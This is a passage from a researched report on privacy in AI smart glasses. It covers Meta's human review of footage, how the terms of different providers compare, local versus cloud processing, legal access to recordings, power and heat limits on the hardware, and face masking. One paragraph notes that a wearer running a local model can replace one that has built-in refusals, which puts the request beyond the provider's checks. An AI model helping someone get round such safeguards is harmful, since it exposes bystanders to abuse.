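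Meta confirmed that it sometimes uses subcontractors to review content that people share with Meta AI, and said that it filters the content first to protect privacy. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, Meta also said that its privacy notice discloses human review and that software blurs faces before a reviewer sees them. Workers objected that the blurring did not always work. Even if it did, a reviewer could still see a body, a bedroom or the number on a bank card.

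Meta states in its terms that it may review people's interactions with its AI. But heise online notes that a buyer would have to read both the terms of service and the privacy policy very carefully to learn that a video might go to subcontractors and human reviewers. Meta's marketing gave a different impression, with phrases such as "built for your privacy" and "controlled by you".

Americans soon sued over this contradiction in federal court, mainly claiming that the advertising misled consumers. Their lawsuit also accuses EssilorLuxottica. A British investigation began as well. The lawsuit and the investigation concern how Meta informed people, not whether it may share the data at all. If Meta lost, it might only have to describe the arrangement more clearly. Consumer advocates in Germany went to court over the glasses in November 2026. Bergt (2026) reported in the newspaper *taz* that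 the advocates see risks for others besides the people whom wearers film against their will.

Accounts of the affair disagree about consent. Fortune (2026) reports that the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training. But in Europe, Meta trains on assistant interactions by default, so a European wearer may never have made that choice. Either way, only the wearer could have agreed or objected, since other people in the footage, such as a partner walking through the bedroom, had no setting to change.

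The Swedish reporters' phone connected to servers in Scandinavia, inside the EU, but reviewers in Nairobi may still see material that passed through those servers. A provider can therefore reassure people about where their data is stored without addressing who can look at it.

### How Google's and Amazon's terms compare

Google's terms already matter to some people who wear Meta's glasses, since an app such as VisionClaw can send the pictures to a Google model, and they will matter more once Google sells its own glasses. Under the terms Google published for its Gemini app in 2025, the company saved conversations to the user's account by default and deleted them after 18 months, or after three or 36 months if the user chose. If users turned saving off, Google still kept each conversation for up to 72 hours to run the service and keep it safe.

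Google also used human reviewers, some of whom worked for outside companies. It disconnected the conversations they reviewed from the user's account and kept them for up to three years, even if the user deleted the original. Google was more cautious than Meta about live sound and video. It used recordings from Gemini Live, its spoken service, to improve its products only if the user separately agreed.

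These terms are for a phone app, and Google may write different ones for glasses. They also don't cover every use of the same model. Google's developer terms allowed it to improve its products with data from the free version of its programming interface, but not from the paid version. Two wearers with identical glasses and assistants could therefore have different protection, depending on whether the assistant's developer paid Google.

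Amazon's Echo Frames glasses have microphones but no camera, so only its terms for voice are comparable. In March 2025 Amazon removed an option that had let owners of a few Echo speaker models process requests on the device without sending recordings to its servers, because, it said, its newer AI features depended on the cloud. Users could still choose to have Amazon delete each recording after processing the request.

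Meta and Amazon tightened their terms within weeks of each other. Amazon required recordings to be sent to its servers but let users refuse storage. Meta, whose assistant already relied on the cloud, removed the option to refuse storage. Amazon's terms expose less, provided the company deletes what it promises to delete. Users cannot check this from home, and even Hamburg's investigators, who had a laboratory and forensic specialists, could not check the equivalent promises about Meta's servers.

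## How exposure changes when processing is local, remote or mixed

The main argument for on-device processing is that if a picture never leaves the wearer's glasses or phone, nobody has to check what a company's servers do with it. But the provider is only one of several parties that might obtain a wearer's recordings, and where the processing happens affects each of them differently.

Some products use mixed processing, splitting the work between the wearer's hardware and servers. For example, the phone might pick out a few frames to send, or turn a picture into text and send only the text.

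### Who might obtain the data

| Who | Local processing | Ordinary cloud | Mixed processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider and its contractors | Need not receive any images | Receive every image sent, and can keep it | Receive the selected images or the text |
| Intruder | Has to break into one wearer's devices at a time | Could reach many wearers' data in one break-in | Can attack both, but finds less on the servers |
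| Police and courts | Have to go to the wearer | Can go to the provider or the wearer | Can go to either, but the provider holds less |
| App developers | Can read whatever the wearer lets their apps open | Also hold copies if the app uses their servers | Also hold whatever the app forwards |
| Thief of the device | Gets whatever it stores | Gets less if the device deletes images after sending them | Gets whatever it stores, including frames not yet filtered |
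| Wearer | Has everything the device saves | The same | The same |

App developers' access depends mostly on the permissions the wearer grants on the phone. Any app with access to the photo library can read an imported photo, whether or not an AI model has processed it. The European Data Protection Supervisor warned in 2019 that smart glasses running Android face the same malicious apps as Android phones.

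A thief can get whatever the device stores, which need not match where the model runs. Gao and colleagues include both live and later processing among the functions of smart glasses. A device that saved a day's video and analysed it overnight while charging would keep the images from the provider, but a thief who took it that evening would have the whole day's footage. The EDPS gives the example of burglars using recordings made at home to work out the layout of a house. With Ray-Ban Meta glasses, a thief would probably get more from the wearer's phone, since even Hamburg's forensic specialists could not directly read the memory chip in the frame.

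### Counting what leaves the wearer's hardware

A simple measure of exposure is the number of images that leave the wearer's hardware multiplied by the average number of people in each. The result is a number of person-images. Suppose a wearer has glasses on for ten hours, with two other people in view on average. A camera that takes one frame a second produces 36,000 frames in that time. All of these figures are invented, as is the filter that forwards 1% of the frames:

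| Arrangement | Images sent | Person-images |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous upload | 36,000 | 72,000 |
| Local filter that forwards 1% of frames | 360 | 720 |
| Fifty questions to a cloud assistant, one image each | 50 | 100 |
| All processing on the device | 0 | 0 |

The filter cuts exposure by 99% compared with continuous upload, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise that 99% of what the camera sees stays on the device. But the filtered device still exposes more than seven times as many person-images as unfiltered glasses whose wearer asks fifty questions. The filter would have to forward only one frame in 720 to reduce exposure to the same level. How often the camera runs can therefore matter more than whether some processing is local.

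Exposure also depends on the surroundings. Asking fifty questions on a station platform with twenty people in view exposes 1,000 person-images, more than the filter does in the example.

The measure describes opportunities for harm rather than harm itself. A picture that a server deletes within seconds counts the same as one that a human reviewer sees or the wearer posts to thousands of followers.

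### What the count leaves out

A wearer who uploads continuously while sitting opposite the same two colleagues for ten hours produces 72,000 person-images, which amount to a record of the colleagues' working day. A wearer who walks through a city may produce the same number from thousands of strangers, most of whom appear for a few seconds. The strangers are better protected as long as nobody links images of the same person, but a provider that receives images from many wearers could have several of one stranger.

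Time and location can reveal a good deal without any picture. The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned Location History, a Google service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes. It could locate the phone to within 20 metres and identify which floor of a building it was on. The government argued that obtaining two hours of these records was too little to count as a search, but the majority disagreed because even a short record can reveal a person's family, political, religious or sexual ties. A request to a cloud assistant also carries a time and a network address that suggests a rough location, and any picture sent with it may show a street sign.

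Microphones can pick up people the camera does not. If a wearer photographs a menu with nobody in the frame and asks a question about it aloud, the recording may include an argument at the next table, but a count of people in the images would not include the people arguing. Phones also emit identifiers in their Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals, and the EDPS points out that smart glasses may let wearers process these, so the glasses could collect data about a bystander who never appears on camera.

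Smart glasses also expose the wearer. According to CNIL, a company may infer the wearer's mood, health or driving habits from the glasses' motion sensor data. The wearer usually sees only an app's interpretation of this data, and may not realise what else someone could learn from it.

### Derived data

The largest omission from the exposure count is derived data, meaning information that software extracts from images or sound, such as captions, transcripts and summaries. Glasses could process every picture locally, delete it at once and send the provider one line of text a minute, such as "8:40, pharmacy, collects a repeat prescription" or "12:15, lunch with Maria, who plans to leave her job". The exposure count would be zero because no image left the device, but the provider would know about the wearer's health and Maria's plans.

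Ten hours of such notes come to 600 lines, or about fifteen pages. That is far less data than the video, so it is easier to send and store, and anyone who has it can quickly search it for "Maria". Deleting the pictures can also do some harm, because nobody can check the image and correct the mistake if the model writes that a man was stealing a bicycle when he was struggling with his own lock.

CNIL notes that European regulators have long advised companies to delete raw sensor data as soon as they have extracted what they need. This is good advice for images, but it doesn't limit what a company extracts. The extracted data can include records such as the log of the assistant's answers that Hamburg's investigators found on the phone.

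Assistants that run errands make it harder to keep all data on the device. An assistant can recognise a product on the phone without uploading a picture, but it has to send the shop the product choice and delivery address to place an order.

### Police, courts and border officers

Google's handling of location data is the clearest evidence that moving data onto people's devices changes what the police can get. In the *Chatrie* case, police investigating the 2019 robbery of a credit union in Virginia had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant. It required Google to search its records for phones that had been within 150 metres of the building in the half hour before or after the robbery. Google first supplied data without names, the officers narrowed the list, and Google then identified three people, including Okello Chatrie. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982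 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

In July 2025 Google began storing Location History on users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. Police can still seek a warrant for a suspect's phone, but they need to have a suspect first. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the Supreme Court should not have taken the case because Google's change had already ruled out further searches of this kind, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

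If a provider of camera glasses kept dated pictures from millions of wearers, the police could ask it who was filming near a crime scene, or search the pictures for everyone who walked past. If the pictures stayed on the wearers' phones, officers would have to find and approach the wearers one by one. That would protect bystanders as well as wearers, since most people in the pictures would have nothing to do with the crime.

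Legal protection for cloud data in the United States has become stronger. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that police conduct a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, when they obtain someone's location data from Google. The majority compared the data to emails and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them. The Court did not decide whether the warrant in the case was valid. A wearer could probably rely on the majority's reasoning for pictures in a cloud account, but a bystander in those pictures would have a weaker claim because the ruling protects people's own records. NC Criminal Law adds that many other apps still collect location data, so police have other sources even after one company changes its practices.

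Users may also be wrong about what a provider still has. In February 2026, police in Arizona were investigating the apparent abduction of Nancy Guthrie, whose Google Nest doorbell camera had detected movement on the night she disappeared. The sheriff said there was no footage because she had no paid subscription and the system had overwritten the data (Michigan Public, 2026). Days later the FBI released video from the camera. The FBI's director said investigators had recovered it from "residual data located in backend systems", but he did not explain how (Fortune, 2026). The case gives wearers a reason not to assume that a provider no longer has a recording just because they can't see it.

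Borders are an exception, because keeping data on the device can expose more of it there. Under the rules that US Customs and Border Protection had followed since 2018, officers could search a traveller's device by hand without suspicion, but they had to disconnect it from the internet first so that they saw only what was stored on it (EFF, 2025). They needed reasonable suspicion or a national security concern for a forensic search. In January 2026 the agency replaced this policy with a directive that still covers cameras and names more kinds of device, such as smart watches, according to BGR's *5 New Devices CBP Can Search When Entering The US*. If officers still don't search cloud data, a traveller with a month of video on a phone risks exposing more at the airport than one who keeps it in an online account.

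### The security case for the cloud

There is a serious security argument for cloud processing. A large provider can employ specialists to monitor its servers around the clock and fix flaws on all of them without waiting for customers to act. Owners of glasses may postpone updates for months, or keep using a pair after the manufacturer has stopped issuing them. CNIL reports that small devices have less processing power and battery life for strong encryption, and that manufacturers find it harder to keep their software secure. People can also lose their glasses, along with any data stored on them.

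An online account also gives the wearer some control after a loss. If glasses are lost or stolen, Luxembourg's data protection authority advises the wearer to change the linked account's password and, where the service allows it, to lock the device or delete its data remotely. It also recommends disconnecting old phones, which may still have access.

The last advantage of remote processing is that servers can run much larger, more accurate models than a pair of glasses can, and a blind wearer who asks for the dose on a medicine bottle needs the right answer. A weak local model may also fail to keep the picture private, because a wearer who gets a poor answer is likely to ask a cloud assistant the same question.

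However, a provider's servers are a much more valuable target than any one phone. An intruder might obtain pictures from thousands of homes, whereas someone who steals a phone obtains one person's. Even a good security team protects the pictures only from outsiders, and does not stop the provider from using them for advertising or training if its terms allow it.

Much of the argument about lost devices also concerns whether pictures are stored, rather than where the model runs. A phone can run the model, answer the question and delete the picture, so a thief who takes the phone does not get the picture. A cloud service can do the same on its servers. Either is safer than keeping copies in both places, as happens when a wearer saves every picture to the phone and backs it up online.

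### Whom each arrangement protects

Local processing protects wearers and bystanders from the provider and its contractors, and makes it hard for police to search many people's recordings at once, but only if the app sends nothing. A wearer can partly test this by disconnecting the phone from the internet. If the assistant still answers, the model is running locally, though the app could upload the picture later. The EDPS considers it difficult or even impossible to prove that a device has no hidden recording function or back door.

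Ordinary cloud processing mainly benefits the wearer, who gets better answers and may lose less data if the device is lost. Bystanders bear the risk of the upload and usually get nothing in return. Mixed processing protects people to the extent that it limits the data, including text, sent to the servers. Masking faces before an upload can help bystanders, and sealed servers can keep the provider from reading what it receives.

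Local, remote and mixed processing all do little to protect a bystander from the wearer. A jealous partner who records an argument at home has the recording whether it is processed on the device, in the cloud or both. In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board published an outside expert's study of smart glasses, based partly on interviews. According to the board's announcement, carried by Europrivacy (2026), people sometimes use the glasses to watch one another and gather evidence. The study also found that wearers differ widely in how well they can use the devices, which creates imbalances of power with the people they record.

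Local processing can remove a check on the wearer. A provider that runs the model on its servers can refuse a request to describe a stranger's body, or close the account of someone who keeps trying. If the wearer runs a freely available model on a phone, nobody else sees the request. The provider can also build refusals into a local model, but a determined wearer can replace it with another. But to police requests in the cloud, the provider has to examine them, so this protection from the wearer leaves the bystander more exposed to the company.

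## What glasses and phones can process with their battery, heat and memory

Most camera assistants still run on servers, partly because glasses have a tiny battery and little memory, and can't get hot because they rest against the skin. These limits explain why the model does not run on the glasses, but they are a weaker explanation for why it does not run on the phone, which has far more energy and memory and usually receives the picture anyway.

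### The energy budget

The Ray-Ban Meta glasses of 2023 have a 160 milliampere-hour battery and the Meta Ray-Ban Display of 2025 has a 248 milliampere-hour one, according to the survey *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026). At the usual voltage of a small lithium battery, 160 milliampere-hours is about 0.6 watt-hours, so glasses that have to last ten hours can use about 60 milliwatts (mW) on average. The larger battery would allow about 95 mW, but it also has to power a display.

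In *Full System Architecture Modeling for Wearable Egocentric Contextual AI*, Lee, Alan and colleagues at Meta (2025) modelled Aria Gen 2, a pair of research glasses with several cameras. They estimated that a comfortable pair can carry 20 to 30 grams of electronics, and that a battery weighing about 10 of those grams could hold 3 watt-hours, enough for an average of 200 mW over a 15-hour day. In their model, the whole device used more power than this whether it processed data on the glasses or uploaded it.

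Commercial glasses do not show how much power each part draws. *EventHOI* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured the power drawn by a small circuit board with a camera, similar to those in home-built smart glasses. *OpenGlass* (Bonazzi, Moosmann and colleagues, 2026) measured its own prototype, which has an event camera, a sensor that reports only the pixels whose brightness changes. It also cites an earlier prototype that detected objects with an ordinary low-power camera. The table converts the results to running times on a 0.6 watt-hour battery.

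| What runs continuously | Power | Time on 0.6 watt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection on a low-power chip, with camera | 63 mW | 9.5 hours |
| Hand gesture recognition, with event camera | 67 mW | 8.9 hours |
| Circuit board doing nothing | 100 mW | 6 hours |
| Board sending data over Bluetooth | 150 mW | 4 hours |
| Board taking one colour picture a second | 700 mW | 51 minutes |
| The same, sending the pictures over Wi-Fi | 1,100 mW | 33 minutes |

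The circuit board is less efficient than a commercial product, since it exceeds the 60 mW budget even when idle. But its power draw during continuous upload would have to fall by a factor of 18 for the battery to last ten hours. Halving it would allow just over an hour of upload. A large model running continuously at an assumed 1,500 mW would empty the battery in 24 minutes.

The two prototypes at the top show what fits. The object detector processed 18 frames a second with a neural network of under a million parameters. Even this small network would use the entire budget, leaving nothing for the speakers, the radio or the assistant.

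### Heat and memory

The battery limits the average power glasses can use over a day, but even with a larger battery, heat would limit how hard they can work for more than a short burst. Lee and colleagues cite an international safety standard that limits the temperature of surfaces people touch to between 43 and 48°C, but they put the limit for comfort at about 40°C because glasses touch the nose and temples for hours. They estimate that glasses can give off one to two watts continuously within that limit. Ray-Ban Meta glasses stop each video after at most three minutes, which Zhang, Cui and colleagues attribute partly to overheating.

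Software that schedules work by battery level alone can let a device overheat. *XR Offloading Across Multiple Time Scales* (2025) simulated head-worn devices that could process a request themselves or send it elsewhere. Local processing raised the temperature at once, and the device cooled more slowly afterwards. A scheduling method that accounted for battery level but not heat exceeded the temperature limit about 5% of the time.

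Memory rules out large models more firmly than power does. Bonazzi and colleagues list 2 gigabytes of working memory for the second-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses. With each parameter compressed to four bits, a model with one billion parameters takes up about half a gigabyte, and one with eight billion takes about 4 gigabytes. The operating system and the camera also use memory. Even when a large model fits, it uses a lot of power because it has to read nearly all its parameters from memory for every fragment of a word it produces.

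Adding memory would use more power, because memory draws power even when idle. Lee and colleagues put the practical limit for a model on glasses at hundreds of megabytes. In their simulations, the models that recognise objects from a large vocabulary were too big for the glasses, so the glasses uploaded colour pictures in every arrangement tested.

### When uploading is cheaper

Sending a picture away to answer an occasional question uses little of the glasses' battery. If the camera and Wi-Fi run for three seconds per question at 1,100 mW, each question uses 3.3 joules, and fifty questions a day would use 165 joules, less than 8% of the battery. If a model small enough to fit on the glasses took ten seconds per question at 1,500 mW, the same fifty questions would use 750 joules, more than a third of the battery. The ten seconds are a guess, but a difference this large would give a manufacturer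 a reason to do the processing elsewhere.

For continuous sensing, whether processing data on the glasses saves power depends on how much data each sensor produces. Lee and colleagues compared uploading the raw data with processing it on the glasses and uploading only the result. Tracking the wearer's hands on the glasses cut total power by 14%, because the hand positions contain far less data than the video. Tracking the eyes on the glasses made almost no difference. Turning speech into text on the glasses increased power by 7%, because compressed sound needs only about 128 kilobits a second and takes little power to send.

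A designer trying to save power has a reason to process video on the device but upload sound, which is bad for bystanders because the sound includes their conversations. Liu and colleagues gave VisionClaw an audio-only mode for long outings, partly to save the battery. This mode still picks up what passers-by say, though it doesn't photograph them.

The paper gives conflicting results for the power used when all the feasible processing is done on the glasses. One passage says this takes about 20% more power than uploading everything, but a figure caption says it takes 16% less. The results for the separate tasks support the caption, since tracking the hands and the wearer's position together saved 22% and speech recognition added 7%. The balance may shift further towards local processing because the researchers expect new manufacturing methods to improve processors faster than radios.

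Lee and colleagues also argue that a record of the wearer's life will eventually outgrow the device's storage and have to move to a server. This is less convincing for compressed data. EventHOI sends about 130 kilobits a second, or roughly 585 megabytes in a ten-hour day. The 32 gigabytes in Ray-Ban Meta glasses could hold nearly eight weeks of such days if nothing else used the space, and a phone with 256 gigabytes could hold more than a year.

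These savings apply only to the glasses. The glasses use about the same energy whether the phone answers the question or passes it to a server, so saving their battery is not a reason to prefer the server. Any reason to prefer it must come from better answers, the phone's battery and heat, or the provider's interest in receiving the data.

### Trigger cascades

A cascade is a chain of sensors and models in which a low-power stage runs all the time and switches on a higher-power stage only when it detects something relevant. Wake-word detection is a familiar example. The microphone that wakes Bonazzi and colleagues' prototype draws about 0.04 mW while monitoring for sound.

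Average power is the trigger's power T plus the heavy stage's power H multiplied by f, the fraction of time the heavy stage is awake:

average power = T + f × H

With a 5 mW trigger and a heavy stage that draws 1,500 mW for 2% of the time, or 12 minutes in ten hours, the average is 5 + 0.02 × 1,500 = 35 mW. The heavy stage accounts for 30 mW of that, so halving its running time would save 15 mW, while halving the trigger's power would save only 2.5 mW. To stay within 60 mW, the heavy stage could run for at most 3.7% of the time, or 22 minutes in ten hours, and that would leave no power for anything else in the glasses.

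False alarms matter most when relevant events are rare. Suppose the relevant moments take up 1% of the day, and the trigger catches 90% of them but also fires during 7% of the remaining time. The heavy stage then runs for about 8% of the day, mostly because of false alarms, and average power rises to about 122 mW. A trigger that looks accurate in a test with many relevant moments can still drain the battery in everyday use.

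Starting the heavy stage also uses energy. Bonazzi and colleagues found that starting their chip and event camera used 97 millijoules, nearly 19 times as much as recognising one gesture. One start a minute adds less than 2 mW to the average power draw, but one a second would add 97 mW. A colour camera also needs time to adjust its exposure and colours. Zhang, Cui and colleagues cut this from up to a second to 150–200 milliseconds by saving the camera's last settings and restoring them at the next start.

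### Sound, gaze and motion as triggers

In *EgoTrigger*, Paruchuri, Hersek and colleagues (2025) used sound to decide when to take pictures for a memory aid that could answer questions such as where the wearer left some medication. They reasoned that people often want to remember what they did with their hands, and that handling things makes noise, as when someone opens a drawer or a pill bottle. A 3.8-megabyte sound classifier examines four seconds of audio at a time and turns the camera on for one second if the audio probably contains such a noise.

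The researchers simulated this on recorded videos by blacking out the frames the camera would have missed. They then had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a server model, answer 340 questions about 50 videos and grade the answers:

| Method | Frames removed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous video | 0% | 77.3% |
| Camera triggered by sound | 54% | 75.7% |
| One frame every five seconds | 79% | 71.9% |

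The first two methods differ by only five or six questions, so the trigger lost very little. It did less well on power, cutting the consumption of a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, from 4.97 to 4.11 watts. Most of that power runs the computer itself, but even after subtracting its idle power, the saving is only a third. The researchers estimate that continuous high-resolution streaming from glasses takes about 770 mW. Streaming 46% of the time would still average about 350 mW, nearly six times the budget. The trigger also fired wrongly 2.4 times a minute in a test on only five videos, and it misses anything the wearer does silently.

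*Reading Recognition in the Wild* (Yang, Alam and colleagues, 2025) describes a trigger that detects when the wearer is reading. Text in view is poor evidence of reading, because streets and shops are full of words that people ignore, so the model combines two seconds of eye movements and head motion with a small patch of the image around the point where the wearer is looking. The patch is 64 pixels wide and covers about 0.2% of the image. When the model detects reading, the glasses can start a larger model to extract the text.

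The team recorded about 100 hours of video with 111 people, including scenes with text that nobody was reading. A model trained only on English worked for other languages written from left to right but struggled with vertical text and text written from right to left, where the eyes move differently. The method also needs cameras pointed at the wearer's eyes, which Ray-Ban Meta glasses do not have. The patch is clearly better for bystanders than a full frame, but it follows the wearer's gaze and spans five degrees, about 17 centimetres at two metres, so it would contain the face of someone the wearer was looking at.

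EventHOI uses motion as its trigger. Each stage removes a kind of movement that is unlikely to come from the wearer's hands:

1. A motion sensor detects walking, and the glasses stop taking colour pictures while it lasts.
2. The software uses the same sensor to estimate how the head is turning, and subtracts that movement from the event camera's data.
3. If a large enough area is still moving, it probably contains the wearer's hands, and the colour camera takes one picture a second.
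4. If nothing triggers the camera, it takes a picture every ten seconds anyway, in case the wearer is holding something still.

The glasses then crop the pictures around the hands and send them to a larger model, which writes a log of what the wearer did. In a 20-hour test with ten people, the system took 58% fewer pictures than a camera running at one frame a second, and the log was only 1.2% less accurate. The system cut the data rate from 0.38 to 0.13 megabits a second, low enough for Bluetooth, which carried about 0.3 with an iPhone in the team's worst measurements.

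While the wearer's hands are still, the system uses 5.8 times less power than a camera that runs continuously, but sensing, detection and Bluetooth together take about 130 mW, twice the budget. Over a whole day it saved only 33% to 41%, excluding the power used by the test computer's operating system. A purpose-built chip would use less power. Bonazzi and colleagues ran their complete gesture recogniser at 67 mW, although its accuracy averaged only about 75% across test subjects.

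### Small models on phones and large models on servers

A phone can already answer a question about a picture without a server. *Phase Matters* (2026), a study of the Snapdragon 8 Elite phone chip, reports that billion-parameter models that handle both images and text can run entirely on consumer phones. *Efficient Deployment of Vision-Language Models on Mobile Devices* (2025) traces the delay in answering to four steps: loading the model, converting the picture into numbers the model can use, processing the question, and generating the answer piece by piece. An app can avoid the loading delay by keeping the model loaded, but the model then occupies several gigabytes of memory that other apps could use.

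In *VueBuds*, Kim, Moudgalya and colleagues (2026) put a small black-and-white camera on each of a pair of Sony earbuds and sent the pictures over Bluetooth to a paired device, which ran the open model Qwen2.5-VL. The cameras switched on when the wearer said a wake word and off after three seconds. Each camera drew less than 5 mW, and sixty questions an hour would use 11–14% more of the earbuds' battery.

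In an online study, 74 people rated how well this system and Ray-Ban Meta glasses answered 17 kinds of visual question, giving them average ratings of 3.33 and 3.32 respectively. The local system used pictures of about 77,000 pixels and replied in under three seconds, while the glasses have a 12-megapixel camera. Kim and colleagues expect that further changes could cut the local system's reply time to 1.14 seconds.

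This is a strong result for local processing, but it compares two complete products rather than two models given the same picture. The ratings measure how good an answer seemed, so a confident mistake can be rated highly. In a separate test with 16 people, the earbuds read text correctly 94.3% of the time, translated correctly 83.8% of the time and recognised 82.5% of objects. Getting one object in six wrong is tolerable for a wearer who can see the object, but dangerous for a blind wearer who relies on the answer. Larger models may also do better on questions that need several steps of reasoning or uncommon knowledge.

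Servers are not always faster. A second project called OpenGlass, unrelated to the gesture glasses, connected a wearable camera to a laptop with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory and compared compressed models running on the laptop with two cloud services, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. *OpenGlass* (2026) attributes Gemini's slowest replies mainly to the network, since the team had to reach it through a virtual private network. A local model's delay depends on the hardware it runs on. A standard hand detector took almost seven seconds per picture on the weak processor in the EventHOI prototype, which has no AI accelerator.

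Questions about hours of video remain the hardest to answer on glasses or a phone. EgoTrigger used a server model for them. In its main tests, EventHOI used an eight-billion-parameter model to write a log of the video. That model would fit on a laptop or a phone with 12 gigabytes of memory. To find out when something happened, however, EventHOI gave the log to much larger server models. This way, the video could stay with the wearer, but the provider would receive a written account of the day.

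| Task | On the glasses | On a phone or computer |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a wake word | Standard in products | Not needed |
| Recognising gestures or a short list of objects | Works in prototypes for most of a day | Practical |
| Tracking head, eyes and hands | Built into Aria Gen 2 | Possible, but the glasses must send video |
| Turning speech into text | Possible, but uses more power than uploading | Practical |
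| Answering an open question about one picture | Model too large | Works, with ratings close to a commercial assistant's |
| Answering questions about a day of video | Model too large | Possible in part; the best results rely on servers |

### What saving power does for bystanders

A cascade that takes fewer pictures also records fewer bystanders, even though its designers only wanted to save energy. EgoTrigger more than halved the number of frames. EventHOI skipped 80% of frames during leisure activities such as watching television, and movement by bystanders and pets caused only 0.3% more recording than necessary.

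But neither system checks whether anyone else is in view. If the wearer chops vegetables while talking to a friend across the table, the noise or the hand movement turns the camera on, and the friend may be in the picture. At its average rate, EventHOI would still take about 15,000 pictures in ten hours, far more than glasses would take to answer fifty questions a day. A memory aid has to be on all day to be useful, so the sensible comparison for a bystander is with today's glasses, whose cameras are off most of the time.

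The sensors that trigger the camera also capture information themselves. EgoTrigger's microphone has to listen continuously, including to conversations that never trigger a picture. Event cameras record much less detail than ordinary cameras, but researchers have reconstructed video from their data, so a company should not treat the data as anonymous.

Processing everything on the device can increase sensing further. The object detector that runs at 63 mW would analyse 648,000 frames in ten hours without sending any to a server. The provider might learn nothing from those frames, but the glasses would still have analysed everyone who came into view. Small batteries and heat now prevent most continuous filming, which protects bystanders by accident. More efficient chips and better triggers will weaken that protection, whether or not the pictures stay on the device.

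## Filtering and masking images before they are sent

To filter images for privacy, the glasses or the phone look for content that should stay private, remove it, and send the rest to the provider's larger model. The provider receives less, and the wearer keeps most of the larger model's abilities. The triggers that save battery power, by contrast, select pictures by noise or hand movement, regardless of who is in them.

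Suppose the wearer asks for a translation of a sign in a street where one person is walking past and another is holding up a phone. A masking system takes four steps:

1. A detector looks for regions that might be sensitive, such as the passer-by's face and the lit phone screen. Some systems recognise a whole place instead, such as a bathroom.
2. A rule or a second model decides which regions to hide. The passer-by's face may count as private, while a face on an advertisement may not.
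3. The software covers those regions.
4. The device sends the altered picture with the question, and the server translates the sign.

A solid block hides a face better than blurring does, because it leaves no trace of the face in the pixels it covers. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, which leaves a weakened version of the original. In 2016 Richard McPherson, Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that neural networks can learn to recognise people from blurred and pixelated faces.

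Masking protects people from the provider only if it happens on the wearer's hardware, before the image is sent. Meta says it blurs faces before its human reviewers see the images, which protects people from the reviewers but not from Meta, whose servers already have the unblurred pictures.

### Refusing rooms and sorting people

In 2014 Robert Templeman, Mohammed Korayem and colleagues presented PlaceAvoider, which let the owner of a wearable camera blacklist rooms such as bathrooms and bedrooms. The software recognised these rooms from particular objects and overall colours and textures, and flagged the pictures for review before any app could open them. A blurred picture of a wall is hard to match to a room, so PlaceAvoider also used the pictures taken just before and after it. In tests on five sets of first-person pictures, it worked despite blur, movement and blocked views.

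*EgoVeil* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) also describes PrivacEye, which closes a shutter over the lens when the scene and the wearer's eye movements suggest a private situation. Closing the shutter protects everything in view, including things no detector would recognise as sensitive. It also stops the assistant from seeing, so it could not tell a blind wearer which bottle by the sink is the shampoo.

BystandAR, which Matthew Corbett and colleagues presented in 2023, hides everyone in view except the person the wearer is talking to. It identifies that person through eye tracking and the wearer's voice, on the assumption that people look at and talk to whoever they are dealing with. In a study with 16 participants, it protected 98.14% of bystanders and left 96.27% of conversation partners visible. It ran on an augmented-reality headset at more than 50 frames a second.

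BystandAR's results are good for an early prototype, but it needs eye-tracking cameras, which Ray-Ban Meta glasses lack. It also leaves a person's face uncovered when the wearer is talking with them. If a pick-up artist wearing the device approached a woman in a shop and talked to her, BystandAR would mask the other customers and leave her visible.

*An Outlook into the Future of Egocentric Vision* (2023) called the research on privacy in first-person video exploratory rather than systematic, probably because few people wore cameras yet. Much of the later work has focused on finding faces more reliably.

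### How many faces a detector finds

Meta developed EgoBlur for Project Aria, its research glasses programme. *EgoBlur* (Raina, Somasundaram et al., 2023) describes a system that finds faces and number plates with an ordinary object detector and blurs a rectangle around each. It runs when a recording enters Meta's research platform, so the researchers see only the blurred version, but the original has already left the glasses.

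The team tested the face detector on two collections. In videos of people from seven countries, it found 99.8% of faces, and the result hardly varied with skin tone, gender or age. In the other collection, recorded with Aria glasses and containing 23,242 hand-marked faces, it found 93.8% of faces in colour video and 89.9% in greyscale. The table compares its results on the colour video with those of MediaPipe, a Google detector designed to run quickly.

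| Faces in colour video from Aria glasses | Found by EgoBlur | Found by MediaPipe |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.8% | 53.3% |
| Wearing glasses | 95.7% | 50.4% |
| Not facing the camera | 92.8% | 29.0% |
| Partly hidden | 89.2% | 35.9% |
| In poor light | 85.4% | 10.9% |
| Cut off | 43.0% | 5.9% |

Some faces counted as found may still be partly visible, because the test accepted any rectangle that overlapped the true one by at least half of the area the two covered together. Number plates are easier to detect. EgoBlur found 99.2% of them in colour video, though Meta filmed them in the car parks of its own offices.

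The comparison with MediaPipe shows that a faster detector can miss more faces. MediaPipe found 99% of faces in the first collection but barely half in video from glasses. So a manufacturer that needs a small, fast detector for a phone can't rely on a score from videos in which people face the camera.

EgoBlur needs a lot of memory and computation for a wearable. Meta's *EgoBlur*, a web page about the second version, lists one model for faces and one for number plates, each about 400 megabytes. They take about 21 milliseconds per picture on a graphics processor and 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor. Glasses have little memory, so the models are more likely to run on the phone. A delay of a second and a half would be tolerable for a single question about a sign, but a phone that took that long per picture could not keep up with one frame a second.

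### What a small miss rate adds up to

The hypothetical local filter that forwards 1% of a day's frames would send 720 person-images. If a detector found and masked 95% of the faces, slightly more than EgoBlur found in colour video from glasses, 36 of those images would still show the person's face.

That is a large improvement, but a person whom the camera sees repeatedly needs the detector to succeed every time. If it finds a face with probability r in each frame, and errors in different frames are independent, the chance of missing it at least once in n frames is

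P(at least one miss) = 1 − rⁿ

For a person who appears in 30 frames, this is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The table gives the results for other detectors.

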